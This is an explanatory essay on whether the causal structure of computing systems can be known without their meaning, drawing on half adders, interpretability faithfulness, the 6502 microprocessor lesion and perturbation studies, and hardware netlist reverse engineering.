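# Faithfulness and understanding in explanations of computing systems: whether true causal structure can be recovered without meaning

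## What it means to be right about causes and to understand a computation

An explanation of a computing system can be correct about which parts affect which others and still leave its reader unable to say what the system computes. This happens to engineers who reverse-engineer a chip, security analysts who read a program whose author has stripped out the names, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained neural networks produce their outputs. The question is whether anyone can recover the true causal structure of such a system without recovering its meaning. The answer depends heavily on how the terms are defined, and most of them can be defined using a circuit of two gates.

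The half adder is a circuit with two input wires, A and B, and two output wires, S and C. Each wire is at a high or a low voltage, which engineers write as 1 or 0. An XOR gate drives S, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. An AND gate drives C, which is 1 when both inputs are 1.

| A | B | C | S | 2C + S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

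Both outputs depend on both inputs, S through XOR and C through AND, and neither output depends on the other. That is a complete causal description at the level of gates. Anyone who has it can work out the state of every wire for any input, even after any tampering.

The semantic description, that the circuit adds two bits, is shorter than the gate description but includes things the gate description lacks. In it, a high voltage stands for the digit 1, and the two outputs form a single number in which C counts double, so that A + B = 2C + S in every row of the table. It also includes a purpose, addition, which makes a C wire stuck at 1 a fault and not just a different circuit. These assumptions are consistent with the gates but don't follow from them alone. A designer who wanted one lamp to show that two switches disagree and another to show that both are on would wire up the same two gates.

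### Causal models and interventions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill to show how a causal model works. The model consists of variables and equations, including Flame = Gas level × Igniter and Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on. Intervening on a variable means overriding its equation and leaving the others unchanged. Suppose the knob is at high and someone sets the flame to low without turning the knob. This changes the meat, which comes out rare, but not the knob or the gas level, which both stay at high.

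*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines causal models without probabilities, which suits circuits and neural networks. A causal model is a pair M = (Σ, {F_X}). Σ lists the variables and their possible values, and F_X is the mechanism of the variable X, a function that gives the value of X from the values of the variables. A hard intervention replaces F_X with a constant. In the half adder, F_S is A XOR B and F_C is A AND B. If an intervention sets C to 1 while A is 1 and B is 0, S stays at 1 because C does not appear in F_S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a causal process from outside the system with no essential connection to human action, so a speck of dust that shorts a wire counts.

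Causal structure means the parts together with these equations. A diagram of arrows contains less information, because it shows which variables depend on which but not how. Ten of the sixteen possible two-input gates depend on both inputs, so a hundred different circuits share the half adder's four arrows, and only one of them produces the table above.

An explanation is causally faithful to the degree that it identifies the causes operating inside the system, and so predicts what interventions will do. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, express this as an inequality, |Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ, where Δℓ is the change an intervention makes to a language model's score for a candidate word, Δ̂ℓ is the change the explanation predicted, and ξ is the error the user will tolerate. They also require that training has prepared the model for the state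 the intervention produces. Otherwise the test measures how the model extrapolates to states it does not normally enter.

### Same outputs, different causes

Behavioural faithfulness is weaker, because it only requires the explanation and the system to give the same outputs. For example, a half adder can also be built by keeping the AND gate for C but computing S as (A OR B) AND NOT C. The truth table is the same, but C is now a cause of S. If A = 1 and B = 0, as before, forcing C to 1 leaves S at 1 in the XOR circuit but changes it to 0 in the OR circuit. Someone who explains one circuit with the other's diagram will therefore predict every row of the truth table correctly but mispredict the result of this intervention.

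Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw the same distinction for neural networks. They define explanatory faithfulness as the extent to which the intermediate states an explanation gives at each layer closely match the network's own over some distribution of inputs. Read literally, this falls slightly short of causal faithfulness. The wires A, B, C and S take the same values in both half adders on all four inputs, so comparing those wires on ordinary inputs would miss the extra arrow from C to S. Elsewhere, they also require the explanation to match the network's causal structure at each stage, which does detect the extra arrow.

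Much practice has relied on a looser idea, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) identified this assumption in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, their survey of how researchers test explanations of language-processing models. The two half adders are a counterexample at the level of gates. The problem remains because some current methods explain a large network through a more readable substitute. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out that if researchers check only that the substitute's outputs match, they cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that behave alike.

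### Convincing, faithful and informative

Jacovi and Goldberg are mainly concerned with a different confusion, between faithfulness and plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text to justify its answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides. So an explanation can improve users' performance without being faithful, and the improvement is not evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject human ratings of faithfulness, arguing that a person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Interventions avoid this difficulty because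 they test an explanation against what the system does rather than relying on a reader's opinion of it.

They also want faithfulness to be a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies, so there will always be some input on which it departs from the model, and a single counterexample should not be enough to reject it. There is no settled way to measure the degree. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a range of proxy tests that rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

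The opposite failure, a faithful explanation that tells its reader nothing, matters more for the question here. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examine systems in which one component selects some words from a text and another classifies the text from those words alone. The selected words are a causally accurate explanation because the classifier receives no other input. But the selector may learn to determine the answer itself and encode it in the pattern of the selection, for instance by choosing words near the start for one answer and near the end for the other. A reader who studies the words themselves would then miss how the answer was conveyed. To test whether this could happen, Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict the systems' decisions from only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews, where chance is 50,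 they scored 69.1 for one system and 54.2 for another. They concede that this does not prove the classifier uses the pattern, but it does show that nothing in the design prevents it from doing so.

Madsen and colleagues describe a milder version, in which an internal variable labeled "sports" also encodes information about gender. The explanation is causally faithful because it predicts exactly what happens when someone turns the variable up or down, but the label is incomplete. They treat the accuracy of labels as a separate requirement, semantic faithfulness.

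### Three senses of semantics

Semantics can mean the function that a system computes, what its internal states represent, or what the system is for. The neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis, from his book *Vision* (1982), help distinguish these meanings. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* illustrates the levels with a cash register. The computational level is the theory of addition, the algorithmic level is a procedure that adds the least significant digits first and carries if the sum exceeds 9, and the implementation level is the wires and transistors.

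The levels do not correspond one to one with the senses. Marr's computational level covers both what a system computes and why, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, so function and purpose share a level. To explain the "why", an investigator has to look outside the machine, at the shop and its customers. Representation belongs to the algorithmic level. Causal claims can be about voltages in the wires or about digits, as in "a sum above 9 produces a carry". Geiger and colleagues call the relation between a coarse causal model, such as the one about digits, and a more detailed one, such as the one about voltages, causal abstraction. Roughly, the two models must agree on the effects of corresponding interventions.

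Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three criteria for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A state represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information, and if the state can misrepresent the property. The C wire of an isolated half adder fails the second criterion because nothing reads it. If it is connected to a further stage of addition, it passes, although nothing inside the half adder has changed. So the content of a state can depend on causal structure outside the part under study. The wire can also misrepresent the carry. If A = 1, B = 0 and C is forced to 1, the outputs read as 3 when the sum is 1. This is an error only if the wire's voltage is interpreted as a carry.

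Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast explanation by purpose (the heart is for pumping blood) with the causal-mechanistic explanation that defines their field, mechanistic interpretability. On that definition, the field does not aim to recover what a system is for.

### What counts as understanding

A common test of understanding is the ability to answer what-if questions. Causal models are designed for answering them, but a clerk could do so by working through a model's equations one gate at a time without knowing what they compute. The test therefore has to exclude running the whole system step by step, and it has to include questions phrased in terms of what is being computed, such as what happens to the total if one of the numbers doubles.

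Another tradition ties understanding to compression. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who draw on the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, hold that someone understands a set of observations when they have an explanation short enough to be useful and rich enough to reproduce the observations or predict new ones. For example, an adder for 32-bit numbers can be built entirely from NAND gates, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. With nine gates for each digit position, it has 288 gates, and its truth table has 2^64 rows, about 18 billion billion. The explanation "it adds" replaces both the list of gates and the truth table. But being short is not enough, since, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand.

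Engineers tend to look for practical abilities. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) describes developers who use interpretability to find out why a model fails, correct it, and edit the facts it stores. Drawing on the computer scientist Tim Miller, Calderon and Reichart also hold that a list of causes becomes an explanation only when someone selects the relevant ones and presents them in terms the audience can follow.

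Replacing a part is a demanding test of understanding. In a larger adder, the stage that handles one digit position consists of two half adders and an OR gate that merges their carries. An engineer can replace the OR gate with an XOR gate and the adder will still add correctly, because the two gates differ only when both inputs are 1, and the two half adders never produce a carry at the same time. The gate equations imply this but don't state it. The swap does change the causal structure, since forcing both carries to 1 now gives a different result. Understanding the adder therefore includes knowing which causal facts can change without affecting its sums. Later experiments measure abilities of this kind.

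### Two readings of the gap

People can clearly know a system's causes without understanding the system. Geiger and colleagues observe that, in an obvious sense, we already know every low-level causal fact about a neural network, including every weight, but that these facts "fail to instill understanding". People disagree about why, and there are two quite different answers.

One is a gap in practice, where the causal structure fixes the answer but the method or its user fails to extract it. The 288 gates are an example. Given which wires carry which digits, the gates determine that the circuit adds, even if a reader fails to notice. Better tools and more time should narrow such a gap, though perhaps not always close it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand everything important in the behaviour of a suitably intelligent system. They offer no argument that this is true,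 and if it is false, some gaps in practice will be permanent.

The other answer is underdetermination in principle, where two or more meanings fit exactly the same causal structure. The adder and the pair of lamps are an example. Further study of the two gates can't decide between these meanings, because the gates are the same in both cases. Whoever reads the outputs has the missing information.

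The semantics of a system can mean the function it computes or the purpose it serves. The same system's gates may determine the function, even if it is hard to find, but leave the purpose undetermined no matter how closely anyone studies them. Each of the seven cases below, starting with a microprocessor whose every transistor had been mapped, involves one or both of these problems.

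## The 6502 microprocessor: every transistor known, the design not recovered

The MOS 6502 is an 8-bit microprocessor from 1975. It ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical version, the 6507, ran the Atari Video Computer System. Engineers understand it at every level, from the layout of the silicon to the instructions in its programs, so it is a good subject for testing methods of explaining unfamiliar systems. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, recorded a simulated 6502 as if it were a brain and analysed the recordings with popular methods from neuroscience. They wanted to know whether this would lead to the design that engineers already knew, but the results fell well short of it.

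The idea came from a 2002 essay by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?* Lazebnik imagined molecular biologists collecting many identical radios, shooting them with metal particles at short range, and matching the damaged components to the faults. They could learn that a radio needs a certain component to make a sound without learning how the radio turns a signal into sound. For Lazebnik, someone who understood the radio could fix a broken one. Jonas and Kording thought a radio was too simple to compare with a nervous system, so they looked for something more complex that people still understood.

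### A complete map and a working simulation

The netlist came from the Visual6502 project. Its members dissolved the chip's packaging in hot sulfuric acid, photographed the silicon through a light microscope in 72 tiles, and traced the layers using software and hand annotation. This gave them 3,510 transistors of the type that switches signals. They could not photograph the layer that shows the locations of pull-up transistors, a second type that keeps a wire at a high voltage until something else pulls it low. The team inferred 1,018 of these from the surrounding circuit, using some knowledge of how engineers build logic gates. The netlist therefore relies a little on knowledge of the design as well as on the photographs.

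A switching transistor has three terminals, and the voltage on one of them determines whether the other two connect. A simulator uses this rule and the netlist to compute the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. The team had also reconstructed the Atari's graphics chip, and together the simulated chips could boot Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall and draw their opening frames. Jonas and Kording recorded ten seconds of each game.

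The simulation is a causal model in the full sense, and it shows that a chip can be simulated perfectly without being understood. It applies the same switching rule to every transistor, a rule that involves no concept of addition, memory or instructions. Like the clerk who works through equations one gate at a time, someone could use the simulation to predict the effect of any tampering and never learn that the chip contains an adder.

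Jonas and Kording set out beforehand what a satisfying account would contain. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, such as one to add the contents of two registers, small stores that hold one byte each. A decoder converts the instruction into control signals that connect the registers to the arithmetic logic unit, which does the addition. A later instruction may write the result back to memory. The arithmetic logic unit contains a byte-wide adder, made partly of one-bit adders, which are made of gates, which are made of transistors. Computer science students learn this hierarchy as undergraduates. The account covers semantics in two senses, the function the chip computes and what its internal states represent, but not what people use the chip for.

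### What the methods of neuroscience found

Only one of the seven analyses worked on the netlist itself. Jonas and Kording applied a clustering algorithm they had developed for brain wiring diagrams to the part of the chip that holds three of the registers. It sorted the transistors into groups by their patterns of connection. One group contained clocked transistors, which retain data. Two others mostly acted as inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and another controlled the traffic between the registers and a shared data line. These groups are real features of the design, but their names came from people who already knew the chip, not from the algorithm. A biologist might well have mistaken the groups for different types of transistor, by analogy with types of cell, although the transistors are all physically the same.

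Five more analyses relied on watching the chip run. Neuroscientists often plot tuning curves, which show how a neuron's firing rate varies with some property of what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor turned on as a firing, and plotted the rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, but none of the five examples they show has a direct role in setting it. The pattern probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

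Other results resembled data from real brains and were equally uninformative. Among 64 transistors, most pairs were hardly correlated, but a model that treated the transistors as independent predicted very poorly how many would switch together. Neuroscientists have reported the same combination in nerve cells. Average activity within regions of the chip was rhythmic, with a spread of frequencies similar to that in brain recordings. These rhythms reflect real periodic activity in the chip, but their particular frequencies and locations are by-products of the computation.

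The fifth method, Granger causality, tests whether one signal's past improves predictions of a second signal beyond what the second signal's own past provides. Jonas and Kording applied it to the average activity of five areas of the chip. The method correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, where the processor keeps results, and that the decoder affects the status bits. But even at this coarse scale, it also indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and during Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

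The analysis that came closest to the chip's semantics compressed the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six signals over time. Jonas and Kording compared these six with 25 signals whose roles engineers know. Two of the six followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the switch between reading and writing memory. The analysis therefore found real and fairly important features of the chip. But the comparison required a list of signals with known roles, which an investigator with an unfamiliar chip would not have.

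### The Donkey Kong transistor

The remaining analysis intervened on the chip. Neuroscientists study lesions, or areas of damage, to find out which parts of a brain an ability depends on. Jonas and Kording imitated this by forcing each transistor on, one at a time, and checking whether the game still drew its first frame. (A lesion in this experiment is therefore a switch stuck in the on position, and the transistor is still there.)

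| Effect of forcing the transistor on | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. The interesting group is the 186 transistors that each stop only one game. Jonas and Kording reject the idea that a transistor is the Donkey Kong transistor because it stops that game and leaves the other two running, and they call the finding "grossly misleading".

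The finding is correct as a causal claim. They forced one transistor on, kept everything else the same, and the game failed. The simulation is deterministic, so the game will fail again whenever someone repeats the experiment.

The label "Donkey Kong transistor" is false as an account of the transistor's function. Suppose the transistor is part of the adder, and forcing it on corrupts one of the carries. If Donkey Kong needs that carry before it draws its first frame, and the other games don't, only Donkey Kong will fail. But the transistor does the same job whichever game is running. A fourth game that needed the same carry would also fail, and so might Pitfall if the test continued past the first frame. The result depends on the transistor, the three programs and the test for failure, but the label treats it as a property of the transistor alone.

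The 1,565 harmless transistors may still have a function, because forcing a transistor on has no effect if it was already on at the time that mattered, or if the game hadn't yet used that part of the chip.

Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, had made a similar point with a thought experiment. A neuropsychologist gathers a hundred computers that have taken hammer blows to different parts and selects those with trouble only in their video output. The damage overlaps at the video card, so she correctly concludes that the display needs the card. She repeats this for the disks and the USB ports and maps which part is necessary for each function. The map is less misleading than the Donkey Kong transistor because a video card is specialised for video, but it still doesn't explain how the card produces a picture. Jonas and Kording say that knocking out the Atari's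 whole graphics chip might likewise locate a function correctly without explaining it.

### Measuring the causes directly

The lesion experiments measured one coarse effect, whether a game started. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) measured the effects of transistors on each other. They needed a system with known causes to test causal discovery, the inference of causes from recordings alone. They did not take the known causes from the netlist because it lists connections but not which end is the cause and which is the effect.

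Instead, they perturbed the transistors in the same simulator. They divided the recording of a game into periods of 128 half-clocks, where a half-clock is half a tick of the processor's clock, and sampled each half-clock in 30 steps. Many transistors have nearly identical recordings over a short period, so Wang and Kording removed the duplicates and kept only transistors with distinct activity. Halfway through each period, they forced one transistor to a chosen value and compared every other transistor's next half-clock with the undisturbed recording. They did this separately for each transistor. The effect of transistor i on transistor j in period m is

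TCE(i, j, m) = E[ |x(j, do(x_i = p), m) − x(j, m)| ]

where x(j, m) is the normal sequence of states of transistor j, do(x_i = p) means forcing transistor i to the value p, and E is the average. If the intervention changes transistor j in 6 of the 30 steps, for example, the effect is 0.2. Wang and Kording then reduced this to a yes or no, with A(i, j, m) = 1 if the effect is above zero and 0 otherwise. These entries form a matrix that shows which transistors affected which others.

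The matrix is nearly empty. In the first period of 128 half-clocks, around 300 of some 36,000 ordered pairs of transistors were causal, or about one in 120. Most periods had 400 to 600 distinct transistors, and so 160,000 to 360,000 pairs, of which typically only about 200 were causal.

Wang and Kording tested how well different methods could recover the matrix from observation. They used four standard methods, including Granger causality, and a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. They trained the transformer on pairs from one half of the chip's transistors during Donkey Kong, using the matrix as the answer key. They tested it on pairs from the other half, at times it had not seen, and on the other two games. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, averaged over five periods. A perfect ranking of the pairs scores 1, while a random ranking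 scores about the proportion of pairs that are causal, which would be 0.008 for 300 pairs in 36,000.

| Method | Donkey Kong | Pitfall | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Mutual information | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| VAR-LiNGAM | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Granger causality | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Trained transformer | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

All of the methods beat chance. The transformer scores far higher than the rest but is still a long way from recovering the whole matrix. It also seems to have learned something general about causes. When Wang and Kording shifted a recording so that the effect came before its cause, the transformer's confidence that the pair was causal fell to almost zero. The standard methods scored low and struggled to find the chip's causes, let alone its meaning, which fits with the errors that Granger causality made in 2017.

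### What the matrix leaves out

The matrix comes from interventions, so the weaknesses of the observational methods don't affect it. It comes closer than most of the 2017 analyses to testing whether someone can know the causes without knowing the meaning. Nothing in it refers to a register, an adder or an instruction, and Wang and Kording's program filled in the whole matrix without representing any of these.

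Wang and Kording do draw one conclusion about function. Forcing transistor 452 on or off at half-clock 960 changed many other transistors, whereas forcing transistor 134 changed none. They explain that transistor 452 affects a transistor directly connected to a wire named cclk, which leads to the clock that synchronizes the rest of the processor. The matrix shows that transistor 452 has wide influence, but the word "clock" comes from the wire's name. People who already understood the chip supplied that meaning, as they did for the 25 known signals.

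However, the matrix contains much less than the full causal structure, so its failure to reveal the design is weaker evidence than it may seem. Its entries show which transistors affect which others, but not how. The matrix also mixes direct and indirect effects. Wang and Kording limited the comparison to one half-clock to reduce this problem, but transistor 452 still affects much of the chip within that time through the clock.

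Removing duplicates also loses information. Two transistors that behave identically while a game runs may behave differently under intervention, as the two half adders did.

The entries also change over time. Transistor 452 had very little effect at half-clocks 704 and 832, in contrast to its effect at 960. Wang and Kording take this to mean that the chip's underlying causal structure changes. They suspect the cause is the graphics chip, which interacts with the processor at a fixed frequency and which they left out of the analysis. The number of causal pairs does tend to jump every 384 half-clocks. But some change of this kind would happen in any circuit with fixed mechanisms. For example, changing one input of an AND gate changes the output only while the other input is 1, even though the gate's mechanism stays the same. The causal structure of the 6502 also stays the same, and the matrix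 shows which effects were visible at a given moment.

Changing one part at a time can also miss causes. If both inputs of an OR gate are 1, forcing either of them to 0 leaves the output at 1, so neither input appears to be a cause. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022) criticises the common assumption that enough single perturbations will reveal a system's causal elements, and takes the 6502 lesions as its main example. An investigator would have to change parts in combination, and 3,510 transistors have far too many combinations to test them all.

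### How much of this bears on the question

Writers often cite the 2017 study as proof that knowing a system's complete wiring does not lead to understanding. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), for instance, states that complete connectivity together with lesion maps, tuning curves and Granger causality fails to recover the 6502's instruction set. This is accurate about the analyses that Jonas and Kording ran. However, most of those analyses were done without the causal structure, so they should not all be treated as evidence about it.

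Tuning curves, correlations, rhythms, Granger causality and the six compressed signals all come from observing a system without intervening. Their failure shows that patterns of activity are a poor guide to a chip's design. Kording agrees that such methods do not establish causes. In a public question-and-answer session (Jonas and Kording, 2017, *PLOS Science Wednesday*), he said that one of the biggest misconceptions in neuroscience is that Granger causality and similar methods measure actual interactions.

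The simulator strongly supports the modest conclusion that someone can have a complete causal model of a chip, good enough to run its software, and not understand it. The netlist result is much weaker, because Jonas and Kording tried only one clustering algorithm on one region of the chip. That algorithm did not extract the design, but the result leaves open whether a better method could. The lesions show that true causal findings can suggest false functions, at least when the interventions are crude and the only outcome measured is whether a game starts.

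These results point to a gap in practice, at least for the function the 6502's circuits compute, and are not evidence for underdetermination in principle. Jonas and Kording remark that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had them, which assumes that the adders can be found in the netlist. However, the instructions for Donkey Kong are in the game's memory rather than the processor, so no study of the processor alone could explain how the game works.

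### Objections and replies

Some critics blamed the experiments rather than the methods. Jonas said in the question-and-answer session that one response to the paper was that it had "simply shown you are a bad experimentalist". A game uses many parts of the processor at once, so it is a poor way to find out what any one part does. Jonas and Kording largely accept this. They write that lesions could have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation, or if they had controlled exactly which code was running. They reply that neuroscientists face the same problem, because it is extremely hard to find a behaviour that uses only one kind of computation in the brain.

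The slides of a related talk, *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*, give possible remedies for the methods' problems. For tuning curves, they suggest running many programs and relating activity to the instructions instead of the screen. For the compressed signals, they suggest recording far more varied states. For the rhythms and Granger causality, the slide reads "No idea!" These remedies seem sensible, but several require the investigator to know already that the chip follows instructions, which is part of what a satisfying account was supposed to reveal.

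In an online discussion of *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2016), anonymous commenters suggested that damaging the game's program instead of the processor would be a better way to study Donkey Kong. One said hackers had worked out programs this way since the 1970s. Another replied that neuroscience has no concept of a program separate from the hardware, so a neuroscientist would not know to try it.

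Others objected that a chip is too unlike a brain. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute, interviewed for Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, pointed out that brains vary in their responses, have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and change their wiring as they learn. Jonas and Kording acknowledge many of these differences and warn against generalising too freely, but they also argue that the chip should have been the easier case because it is smaller, deterministic and fully accessible. The dispute matters a great deal for neuroscience but less here, because the 6502 is a computing system whether or not it resembles a brain.

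The most important objection here is that engineers can understand a chip from data like these. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster describes how an investigator might do it, first by setting the voltages on a single transistor and observing its behavior, then by testing a handful of transistors together to identify the logic gates, and then by testing small circuits such as an adder. Once the investigator knows what each module does, the wiring diagram shows how they fit together, which gives the hierarchy an electrical engineer would want. The procedure uses only interventions and the netlist. If it works, the causal structure was enough, and the 2017 attempt failed because of its choice of experiments.

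Benster's procedure depends on knowing where one module ends and the next begins. Benster raises this as the difficulty for brains, but it also applies to an unfamiliar chip. There are enormously many ways to divide 3,510 transistors into groups, and most groups compute nothing worth naming. Engineers narrow the search because they expect to find adders, registers and decoders, and know what these look like. Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University told Communications of the ACM that he thought it unfair to judge a whole field by what a few people could deduce about one chip. He agreed, though, that data are necessary but not sufficient, which is why theorists try to work out from deeper principles what a circuit should look like.

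Jonas and Kording conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but would not do so with the approaches they currently use. No later experiment on the 6502 seems to have tested this conclusion, apart from Wang and Kording's perturbations, which had a different aim. Better evidence comes from engineers who must work out what a circuit does from an unlabelled netlist.

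## Circuits and programs with their names removed

Analysts studying an unfamiliar chip often have a netlist like the 6502's but no manual. Those studying a program may have every instruction but none of the names its programmers chose. In both cases the causal structure is complete, only the labels are missing, and nobody has used cryptography to hide how the system works. If causal structure is enough to recover meaning, analysts should be able to recover it from these systems, at least with effort.

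### What synthesis deletes

Chip designers usually write a description at the register-transfer level (RTL) rather than drawing gates by hand. The description resembles a program, with named multi-bit values and operations on them, such as total = price × quantity. A synthesis tool then converts it into gates. The gates must compute the same outputs, but the names and the hierarchy of modules are lost. A 16-bit value becomes sixteen separate wires with nothing to show that they belong together, and one multiplication sign can become more than a thousand gates.

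Synthesis changes the circuit itself as well as deleting its names. To save space, the synthesis tool may merge logic from neighbouring modules, so that one gate serves both an adder and the comparator next to it. The boundary between the two modules then exists only in the designer's file, so an analyst who recovers it learns how the designer divided the chip rather than how its gates are arranged.

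### From gates back to functions

Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering. They divide netlist analysis into four steps: partitioning, module identification, algorithmic recovery and sensemaking.

Partitioning sorts the gates into groups. Gates in the same module tend to have more connections to each other than to the rest of the chip, so clustering algorithms can find many modules. Analysts find which wires form a number by looking for repeated patterns of logic. All the bits of a number usually go through the same computation, so the logic around each bit looks alike, and one control signal often governs them all. The circuits that control what happens next lack this regularity, which helps analysts distinguish them from the circuits that handle data.

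Module identification assigns a function to each group. An analyst can compare the group's wiring or behaviour with a library of known circuits. Comparing behaviour still works when a designer has built a familiar function in an unfamiliar way. The analyst also has to work out which wire carries which digit. In an adder, the least significant input bits can affect many of the outputs through the carries, while the most significant bits affect only a few. So although a lone half adder doesn't show that C counts double, a larger adder gives good evidence of the order of its digits. Once the analyst has a hypothesis, such as that the group multiplies two numbers, a program can often prove that it holds for every possible input, or refute it.

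In algorithmic recovery, the analyst combines the modules into a procedure by reconstructing the states that the control logic passes through and working out what happens to the data in each one. Few papers attempt this. Karadağ and colleagues describe one in which a team traced simulations of a circuit on real inputs and built a tool that wrote a Python program reproducing the circuit's behaviour.

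Sensemaking is the step of interpreting the recovered algorithm in the setting where people use the chip. Karadağ and colleagues call this step largely unexplored and say that earlier work has proposed only manual analysis by experts in the relevant field. The step that depends most on purpose is therefore the least automated. This fits the view that a chip's gates don't determine its purpose, but it is weak evidence for it, because researchers in any field tend to automate the easier steps first.

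Almost all published methods for the earlier steps assume a netlist without errors, which is unrealistic for one traced from photographs, and some assume that the analyst has already divided the gates into modules perfectly. Karadağ and colleagues tried to repeat the results of every paper that had released usable tools or data, and could reproduce the key results of only seven.

### People working on netlists

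Becker, Wiesen and colleagues (2020), in *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes*, watched eight students and one expert analyse a netlist that had no component names, module boundaries or hierarchy. The students had completed a 14-week training course. Their two-week task was to find and remove a watermark, a small hidden circuit that lets a design's owner prove that someone has copied it. They used HAL, a program that displays netlists and runs analysis scripts, and the researchers logged everything they did in it.

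Only 54 of the netlist's 4,653 components mattered. Four were useful landmarks, and the other 50 looked like possible parts of the watermark, though only 30 of them were. The analysts worked in three phases, finding candidates, checking them and then making the change. The results also suggested that people with better working memory might be more efficient, but eight students are too few to establish this.

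The students knew what they were looking for because they had the paper describing the watermarking scheme. Becker and colleagues say this is typical, since analysts of large netlists usually have a narrow objective and an initial hypothesis. Having a known target also limits what the study can show about understanding, because someone could remove the watermark by examining about 1% of the components without learning what the rest compute.

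Experts are scarce, so the same group designed puzzles that people without training could attempt. In *REVERSIM* (Becker, Wiesen and colleagues, 2023), each puzzle is a small circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with three switches and up to three outputs. The player must find switch settings that light every lamp and keep current away from every danger sign. Players lose points and have to wait after a wrong answer, which discourages them from trying all eight settings.

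The researchers tested 170 people, 109 of whom had little relevant knowledge. The puzzles separated strong players from weak ones over a wide range of difficulty, and people with higher scores on a test of mental processing speed tended to do better. Players with intermediate knowledge had results similar to those of novices on the simpler puzzles, but on the harder ones they did better in some cases and worse in others. Fourteen professionals who tried the puzzles recognised methods from their own work, such as reasoning backwards from an output to the inputs.

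These puzzles test causal reasoning almost exclusively. A player who lights the lamp has worked out which inputs lead to which outputs but never has to say what the circuit computes, and that function may have no name. Some puzzles contain a gate whose function the game conceals. Most of the professionals solved these without identifying the gate, so success doesn't require knowing the full causal structure. In *I see an IC*, Walendy, Becker and colleagues (2024) tracked the eye movements of 41 people as they worked on puzzles from the same collection and asked them to describe their thoughts. This method can show why a player chose a setting as well as whether it was right, so it is better suited to measuring understanding.

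### Exact recovery with a language model

*RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that gates can be enough. Its system combines a language model with specialised circuit-analysis tools. The model selects the tests, proposes a description in RTL and revises it when a check fails. A separate program checks whether the description is equivalent to the original circuit.

Tang and colleagues used 30 netlists from a 2022 contest, with between 35 and 91,584 gates. Their system found a compact description of each netlist and proved that the description gives the same outputs as the netlist for every possible input. The largest netlist computes a sum of 13 products. Two earlier methods were reported to succeed on 23 and 26 of the netlists. One of them, WolFEx, counted a description as correct if no counterexample was found within a time limit, which is not a proof.

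The tools find such expressions mainly by setting inputs and observing outputs. Setting every input to zero shows any constant the circuit adds. Varying one number at a time shows how the output depends on it, and varying two together shows whether the circuit multiplies them. In one netlist, the model's first description failed the check, so the model requested tests near a boundary. When two inputs summed to 511, the sum contributed 511 to the output, but a sum of 512 contributed −512. A signed 10-bit value ranges from −512 to 511, so the model inferred from the circuit's responses alone that the circuit treated the sum as such a value. The corrected description passed.

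To prove that a description is correct, the checker can turn gates into algebra. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with the half adder. If A and B are the integers 0 or 1, then XOR is A + B − 2AB and AND is AB. So

S + 2C = (A + B − 2AB) + 2AB = A + B

The gates satisfy this equation whatever anyone uses them for, but someone still has to decide to read the two outputs as one number.

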